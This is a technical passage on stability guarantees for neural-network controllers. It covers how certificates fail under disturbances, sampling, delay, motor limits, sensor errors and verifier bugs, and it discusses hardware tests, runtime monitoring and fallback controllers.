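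A controller can also check the network's plan while the plant runs. *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023) describes a method in which the network outputs a whole sequence of actions at every step. If the new sequence violates a constraint, the controller continues with the safe sequence it already has. If the new sequence is valid, the controller uses whichever of the two has the lower objective value. This guarantees constraint satisfaction and convergence without a bound on the network's error, but the controller needs a valid sequence to start with and must simulate each new one.

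In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) repair invalid plans by solving a short series of convex problems. For a system of two water tanks, up to ten corrections raised the share of valid plans from 38.56 to 99.92 per cent. The corrected controller took 1.3 milliseconds per action on average, compared with 140 for the original. A valid plan keeps the plant stable near the target if its objective value is close enough to the optimum. They check this closeness by branch and bound, but part of the check uses random samples and may be wrong for a small share of states, so the check alone does not prove stability, as they point out.

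## How guarantees fail in operation

A correct stability theorem applies to a real machine only if the machine meets the theorem's conditions. For the one-variable plant under u = −2x, with V = x² and α = 1, the conditions are that the disturbance stays within 0.5|x|, the controller acts continuously, its force is unlimited and its measurements are exact. Each condition fails in a recognisable way, and simple arithmetic shows how far it can be violated before the loop diverges.

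### A disturbance larger than its bound

Suppose the disturbance is w = θx. Under u = −2x, the closed loop is ẋ = (θ − 1)x, and V falls at the rate 2(1 − θ). At the stated bound, θ = 0.5, V falls at exactly the guaranteed rate of 1. At θ = 0.8, the disturbance exceeds its bound, but V still falls at a rate of 0.4. At θ = 1.2, the state doubles every 3.5 time units.

The first symptom of a failing guarantee is slow convergence, when the Lyapunov function V decreases by less than the certificate specifies. A heavier payload or a worn bearing can keep the loop in this condition for a long time before a further change makes it unstable, so an operator who watches only for divergence gets the warning late.

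The fix is to widen the disturbance bound and compute a new certificate. For a bound of δ|x| and α = 1, the gain must be at least 1.5 + δ, which is 2.7 for δ = 1.2. With a motor limit of |u| ≤ 1, the wider bound also shrinks the set of states from which the plant can always return, from |x| < 0.67 to |x| < 0.45. A controller that projects the network's actions can use the new bound directly in the projection. The matrix P must then be recomputed by solving a linear matrix inequality with the new bound, or some states may have no allowed action.

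The same slack absorbs small errors in a disturbance bound fitted on a grid. If the true disturbance reaches 0.6|x| between grid points, the guaranteed rate drops from 1 to 0.8, and the loop still converges. A certificate with α close to zero cannot absorb an error of this size.

### Sampling and delay

The projection for the one-variable plant requires xu ≤ −2x². This puts no upper limit on the strength of the push, so it allows u = −50x. In continuous time, such a policy brings the state back very quickly. A simulator that updates the action every 0.05 time units computes

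x_next = x + 0.05(x + u + w),

and with u = −50x and no disturbance, each step multiplies the state by −1.45. To converge under every allowed disturbance, the gain must stay below 40.5. A real motor that holds each command for the whole interval does slightly worse, with a factor of −1.51 and a limit of about 39.8.

In this failure, the state changes sign and grows in magnitude at every update, while the motor pushes hard in alternating directions. With the real motor, a state that starts at x = 0.01 passes 1 in twelve updates.

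Few designers would choose a gain of 50, so a change of computer is a more likely cause of instability. With the simulator's formula, the policy u = −30x multiplies the state by −0.45 at each step of 0.05, which is stable. If the new processor takes twice as long, the step becomes 0.1 and the factor becomes −1.9, so the system is unstable.

Donti and colleagues prove stability in continuous time, but they run their controllers in fixed steps of 0.01 to 0.05 seconds, for which no theorem guarantees stability.

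A discrete-time certificate closes this gap. Suppose the distance to the target must shrink by at least 2.5 per cent per step, which matches α = 1. With the simulator's formula, the allowed actions at x = 1 then run from −40 to −2. For a plant with several variables and steps of length h, a sufficient condition is

‖P^(1/2)(x + h(Ax + Bu))‖ + h‖P^(1/2)G‖ ‖Cx + Du‖ ≤ ρ‖P^(1/2)x‖,

where ρ < 1 is the required shrinkage. The set of actions that satisfy it is convex, so projection still works, provided that P comes from a discrete-time inequality that keeps the set nonempty. The repair has its own assumptions. The interval must be the one in the proof, and the bound on w must cover everything the disturbance does between two updates, as well as the error of the discrete model.

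Delay is a separate problem, because a controller can update very often and still act on old measurements. If the action at time t depends on the state at time t − τ, the undisturbed loop with gain k is

ẋ(t) = x(t) − kx(t − τ).

With feedback gain k, the loop is stable as long as the delay τ is below arccos(1/k)/√(k² − 1). The numerator is the phase margin in radians, and the denominator is the frequency at which the loop starts to oscillate. The limit is 0.60 time units for k = 2 and only 0.031 for k = 50. A steady disturbance w = 0.5x lowers the limit for k = 2 to 0.55. A disturbance that varies over time may lower it further, but the state still converges for delays up to 0.44, by a small-gain argument.

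Near the limit, an operator sees a smooth, slowly growing oscillation. With k = 2, one cycle takes about 3.6 time units, so the oscillation is easy to distinguish from the sign changes that slow sampling causes.

If the delay is known, the controller can use the model to predict what the state will be when the action takes effect, but the prediction leaves out the disturbance. With τ = 0.1, a disturbance of 0.5|x| shifts the state by about 5 per cent, so the gain of 2 acts like a gain of at least 1.9, which is still above the limit of 1.5. If the delay is uncertain, the designer can include it in the proof as an uncertain block with memory, like the motor lag in the matrix-inequality method. Lowering the gain also helps, but it weakens the response to disturbances.

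### Motor limits and the edge of the certified region

With |u| ≤ 1, the inequality V̇ ≤ −V holds only for |x| ≤ 0.5, and the worst disturbance drives the state away from the origin once |x| exceeds 2/3. Under that disturbance, a state starting at x = 0.66 returns to 0.5 in 2.1 time units, while one starting at x = 0.67 takes 3.1 time units to reach 1, where the plant can no longer recover even without a disturbance. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on because both states move by less than 0.01 in the first half time unit. The motor runs at its limit in both cases, so a command that stays at the limit is a better warning than the motion of the state.

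A brief shock can also push the plant out of the certified region. Suppose a gust of w = 1 strikes at x = 0.3, where the bound allows only 0.15. If the gust lasts 0.5 time units, the state reaches 0.59, which is still inside the region. The guarantee applies again once the gust ends, because a Lyapunov proof depends only on the present state. If the gust lasts 0.7 time units, the state reaches 0.72, which is outside the region, and a disturbance within the normal bound can then drive it away permanently.

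The current value of V is a useful measure of reserve. A designer can increase the reserve by using a stronger motor or keep the normal operating range well inside the certified region. Including the motor limit in the certificate gives the operator the correct boundary for that region.

### Sensor errors and false readings

If the sensor reads x + v with |v| ≤ 0.1, the policy applies u = −2(x + v), and the state is guaranteed to settle only within 0.4 of the target. With a general gain k, this radius is 0.1k/(k − 1.5). The robust LQR gain of 3.42 reduces it to 0.18, and a gain of 10 reduces it to 0.12. No gain brings it below 0.1, and sampling and delay rule out very high gains.

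Two failures that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Without a motor limit, a sensor error of 0.17 would leave the state within 0.68 of the target. With a motor limit of 1 and the same error, the worst disturbance can carry the state from the target past 2/3, where the motor is too weak to bring it back. This becomes possible once the sensor error exceeds 1/6.

Ordinary sensor noise changes sign and partly cancels, but an attacker can keep pushing the reading in the most harmful direction. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) proves limits on the state and the action when such an attack continues indefinitely with a bounded size at every step. The method searches for a range of readings that the loop never leaves. A neural-network verifier bounds the action for all readings in a candidate range,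 and the plant model then bounds the readings that those actions can produce. The candidate works if it contains all of the resulting readings.

For the one-variable plant, a reading error of 0.1 changes the action by at most 0.2. If |x| stays within r, the disturbance stays within 0.5r. The loop ẋ = −x + (inputs) then keeps |x| within 0.2 + 0.5r, which is at most r when r is at least 0.4, the same radius as before.

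The argument does not require the policy to be continuous, so it also covers quantised readings. A sensor that rounds to the nearest 0.1 has an error of up to 0.05, which gives r = 0.2. On a cart-pole, Wang and colleagues certified robustness about five times better than a method based on the network's Lipschitz constant. They also built an attack that found weaknesses that extensive random simulation had missed. They guarantee that the state stays within limits, but not that it converges.

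A false reading is hard to detect because it can look exactly like a disturbance. Under u = −2x, a constant reading error of 0.1 brings the plant to rest at x = −0.2, where the sensor reads −0.1. A real force of −0.1 with an accurate sensor produces the same steady reading and the same action. The operator cannot distinguish the two cases from this data, although the true state is twice as far from the target in the first case. A second sensor that does not share the fault lets the operator distinguish them, as long as the attacker cannot reach both sensors.

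### Errors in the proof itself

Numerical solvers stop when the error falls below a tolerance, so the matrices they return may violate the inequality slightly. Suppose the result satisfies only

V̇ + αV ≤ η‖x‖²

for some small η > 0. Since ‖x‖² is at most V/λ_min(P), where λ_min(P) is the smallest eigenvalue of P, the true decay rate is at least α − η/λ_min(P). With η = 10⁻⁸ and λ_min(P) = 1, the loss is negligible. With λ_min(P) = 10⁻⁸, it is 1, which wipes out a guarantee of α = 1. Badly scaled problems, such as those that mix metres with radians per second, are prone to such small eigenvalues. Dividing each variable by its largest expected value before solving often helps.

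Another weakness of neural-network verifiers is that they model exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds every result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because single precision cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. The order of operations also affects the result, so the same network can give different outputs on two processors.

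Rounding can void a stability guarantee, as the contrived controller u = −2x(2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴) shows. A verifier that works in double precision finds u = −2x and certifies the loop. On a single-precision chip, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the action is always zero and the state diverges. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such numbers, but someone could insert them deliberately. In a typical small controller, rounding might change the action by around 10⁻⁶. The earlier result for action errors implies that the one-variable state would then settle within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the target.

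Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for them with small networks trained to violate a property only at well-hidden inputs. Since a violation is known to exist, a verifier that reports a proof must be wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou 2023. The bugs in α,β-CROWN matter most here because several of the learned Lyapunov functions described earlier rely on it. Those certificates may still be valid, since a bug may affect only certain operations or settings, but the discovery is a reason to rerun old proofs with a corrected version or a second verifier. The α,β-CROWN team later proposed the benchmark for *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), so verifiers are now tested on it publicly.

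A designer can require a proof whose margin exceeds any plausible rounding error, or use a verifier that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certificates for networks as they run in floating-point arithmetic. These repairs assume that the deployed software performs the analyzed operations, so a new compiler or chip can require a new check.

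Some gaps are deliberate. For example, verifiers skip a small neighbourhood of the target. The α,β-CROWN check of Junnarkar and colleagues skips all points where the state, the disturbance and the uncertain signal have a combined size below about 0.03.

### Tests on real machines

Most of the evidence for certified neural controllers comes from simulation. Donti and colleagues, Junnarkar and colleagues, and Alsmeier and colleagues all tested their methods only on simulated plants. A simulated test can confirm that the software matches the theorem, but it provides little evidence about whether a real machine meets the theorem's conditions, because the researchers wrote the simulated plant.

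The clearest example of a proof matching a machine is a small balancing robot. In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 36 ReLU neurons to imitate a robust predictive controller that was too slow for the robot's Raspberry Pi. Two more neurons enforce the motors' 2-volt limit. They then used a sum-of-squares program to prove local stability and certify a region of starting states.

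The proof applies to a linear model that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, the same interval at which the robot's software runs, so it accounts for sampling. It also accounts for the voltage limit, but not for the nonlinear terms, the play in the gears or errors in the state estimate, which the robot computes from its accelerometer, gyroscope and wheel encoders.

Detailleur and colleagues ran each of two tasks five times for 40 seconds, starting every run inside the certified region. The network stabilised the robot. When the robot had to stand still, its typical position error was 1.7 centimetres with the network and 2.8 with LQR, and its largest error was 4.6 centimetres with the network and 8.5 with LQR. The robot moved more roughly with the network, with nearly twice the typical error in pitch rate.

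In the second task, where the robot had to follow a moving target, the largest pitch error was 0.33 radians, 50% above the predictive controller's limit of 0.22. Detailleur and colleagues attribute part of the constraint violations to play in the gears. They designed the predictive controller to tolerate an input error of 0.075 volts, to cover the difference between its output and the network's. The actual input error may have been larger, because the voltage needed to overcome the motors' dead band, below which they do not turn, was uncertain by about 0.1 volts. The robot's success is good evidence that the control loop had some margin, but ten runs on one robot are too few to show how much.

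Pries and Ryll's controller kept a quadrotor closer to a racing trajectory in strong wind than two standard controllers did. Their stability proof requires a base controller that already stabilises the quadrotor and, when the model is inexact, a limit on the network's gain. They do not report such a limit for the network they flew. The flight took place in an arena with accurate position measurements, so it did not test the sensor condition.

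One of the premises fails in simulation. Each entry in the table covers 30 trajectories of a 0.72-kilogram drone. The base controller is the same design without the neural network.

| Change to the simulated drone | Base controller, crashes | Predictive controller, crashes | With network, crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% less mass | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| 30% more mass | 7% | 10% | 0% |
| 10-newton outside force | 0% | 0% | 0% |
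| 15-newton outside force | 7% | 27% | 3% |

A force of 15 newtons is about twice the drone's weight. The base controller crashed in two of the 30 runs under that force, so it did not always stabilise the drone, and the theorem no longer applied. The network reduced the number of crashes to one. Pries and Ryll had trained it with random forces of up to 20 newtons, so its training covered forces this large.

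Olkin and colleagues report that in earlier work, humanoid robots walked outdoors using controllers trained with Lyapunov-based rewards. Their theorem does not cover trained networks, so this result shows that the training method works but does not test a stability certificate.

Proofs are being extended to larger models. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller for a ten-state quadrotor model and verified a region in which trajectories converge towards one another. Training and verification together took less than ten minutes. The verifier checks 2ⁿ corner cases for n states, or 1,024 here, in parallel on a graphics processor. How well the result carries over to a real quadrotor depends on the model's accuracy.

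Neither the balancing robot test nor the quadrotor test measured the disturbance on the machine and compared it with the proved bound throughout the run. Without that comparison, a successful run could mean either that the guarantee's conditions held or that they failed and the loop had enough margin to stay stable anyway.

### Monitoring the conditions

A guarantee with so many conditions may seem to be worth little. But an uncertified network depends on the same motors, sensors and timing, and nobody has worked out how far each of them can degrade before it loses control. A certificate supplies those limits in advance, and an operator can monitor them. For the one-variable plant with u = −2x, a motor limit of 1 and two independent sensors that are each accurate to 0.1, the plan could look like this:

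| What to log | Raise an alarm when |
|---|---|
| Estimated disturbance divided by \|x\| | it exceeds 0.5 |
| Distance from the target, \|x\| | it exceeds 0.5 |
| Time from measurement to action | it exceeds the value in the proof |
| Commanded force minus applied force | it differs from zero |
| Difference between the two sensors | it exceeds 0.2 |
| V(x(t)) multiplied by e^t | it rises beyond the sensors' accuracy |

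The last row is a check on the proof. If the product in that row rises while every other quantity stays within its limits, the likely causes are a coding error, a false certificate or an unlisted condition.

Some of these quantities are hard to measure. A monitor estimates the disturbance by comparing the observed change in x with the change the model predicts. If two readings 0.05 time units apart each have an error of 0.1, the estimated rate of change can be wrong by 4, which is too much to check a bound of 0.5|x|. Averaging over one time unit reduces the total error in the estimated disturbance to about 0.3 but delays the alarm. Close to the target, where the bound is nearly zero, no realistic sensor is accurate enough to confirm that the disturbance is within it.

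Monitoring a certificate can reveal problems that a count of accidents would miss. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) uses barrier functions, which are positive at safe states and should stay positive throughout a run. Four combinations of vehicle and controller each made 288 runs among obstacles. None collided, but a barrier function became negative in 31 of the 1,152 runs, showing where the safety condition failed. If the runs were independent, a combination with no collisions in 288 runs could still have a collision rate of about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The evidence is weaker than that because twelve starts shared each map, so the runs were not fully independent.

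### Fallback controllers

A monitor can also hand control to a simpler controller. The switch must happen while the fallback can still recover, so the threshold depends on how fast the monitor reacts. Suppose the fallback in the one-variable plant is u = −2x, limited to |u| ≤ 1, which recovers from |x| < 2/3. Suppose also that a software fault makes the main controller push in the wrong direction at full strength under the worst-case disturbance. The monitor must then switch by |x| = 0.57 if it checks every 0.05 time units, and by |x| = 0.32 if it checks every 0.2. A sensor error of 0.1 lowers each threshold by a further 0.1.

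Slow or inaccurate monitoring reduces the region in which the network may operate. The backup policy of Yun and colleagues, which a controller checks by simulation at every step, has a similar effect. The tightened constraints of Alsmeier and colleagues make online checks unnecessary, but they permanently exclude part of the operating range.

A fallback protects well against faults in the network, but less well against a wrong model if its own proof uses the same model. If the true disturbance reaches 1.2|x|, the fallback in the example cannot bring the state back, however small the deviation. Even a fallback with a gain of 2.7 would recover only from |x| < 0.45 because of the motor limit, so a switch at 0.57 would come too late. A useful fallback needs a wider disturbance bound than the main controller, and ideally a separate sensor and processor.

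### Estimating the disturbance online

A controller can also estimate the disturbance and cancel it. Suppose a steady wind d acts on the one-variable plant. Under u = −2x, the state settles at x = d. If the controller also subtracts an estimate d̂ of the wind, so that u = −2x − d̂, the state settles at the estimation error d − d̂.

The estimator must compromise between speed and noise. Let it correct d̂ at the rate L, let the wind change by at most 0.1 per time unit, and let the sensor be accurate to 0.01. Once the starting error has died away, the estimation error is at most

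0.1/L + 0.01(2L + 1).

The first term comes from changes in the wind and the second from sensor noise. The bound is 0.22 for L = 0.5, 0.10 for L = 2 and 0.22 for L = 10, because the estimator is too slow to track gusts when L is low and follows the sensor noise when L is high.

Neural networks can help when the disturbance depends on the state in a complicated way. Neural-Fly, a 2022 method for drones in wind, trains a network in advance on flight data and adjusts only a small set of linear coefficients during flight. *Neural Barriers* (2026) describes a method that keeps training the network itself. In its experiments, a 38-gram Crazyflie quadrotor had to stay at least 1 metre from the centre of each obstacle while the network learned the forces missing from the model.

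The quadrotor's computer stored up to 7,200 samples, about one minute of data. The drone had to fly without the network's correction until the computer had collected enough data and trained a first model. Although a motion-capture system measured the position 120 times a second, errors in the estimated state made both the training data and the network's predictions noisy. An alternative was to train the network in advance, first on 150 seconds of flight with a robust controller and then on another 150 seconds with the learned controller. The second stage matters because a new controller takes the drone into different states, where the first model may be wrong.

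Cancelling the estimated disturbance can itself destabilise the loop. If the disturbance depends on the action, each estimate changes the action, which changes the disturbance and then the next estimate. The same feedback path limits the network's gain in the Youla structure when the model is wrong. A fast estimator can also hide a developing fault, because the machine keeps performing well while the correction grows. For this reason, the estimate d̂ belongs in the log too.

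The designer chooses how much the guarantee depends on the estimate. In the projection, the worst-case bound requires u ≤ −2 at x = 1. If the projection instead assumes that an estimate of w = −0.3 is accurate to within 0.1, the requirement relaxes to u ≤ −1.3, because the disturbance acts in the same direction as the control. The controller can then push less, but the proof fails whenever the estimate is wrong by more than 0.1. A more cautious designer can keep the limit of −2 in the projection and use the estimate only in the action that the network proposes. The estimate can then improve performance, and the original certificate holds even if the estimate is wrong, as long as |w| ≤ 0.5|x|.
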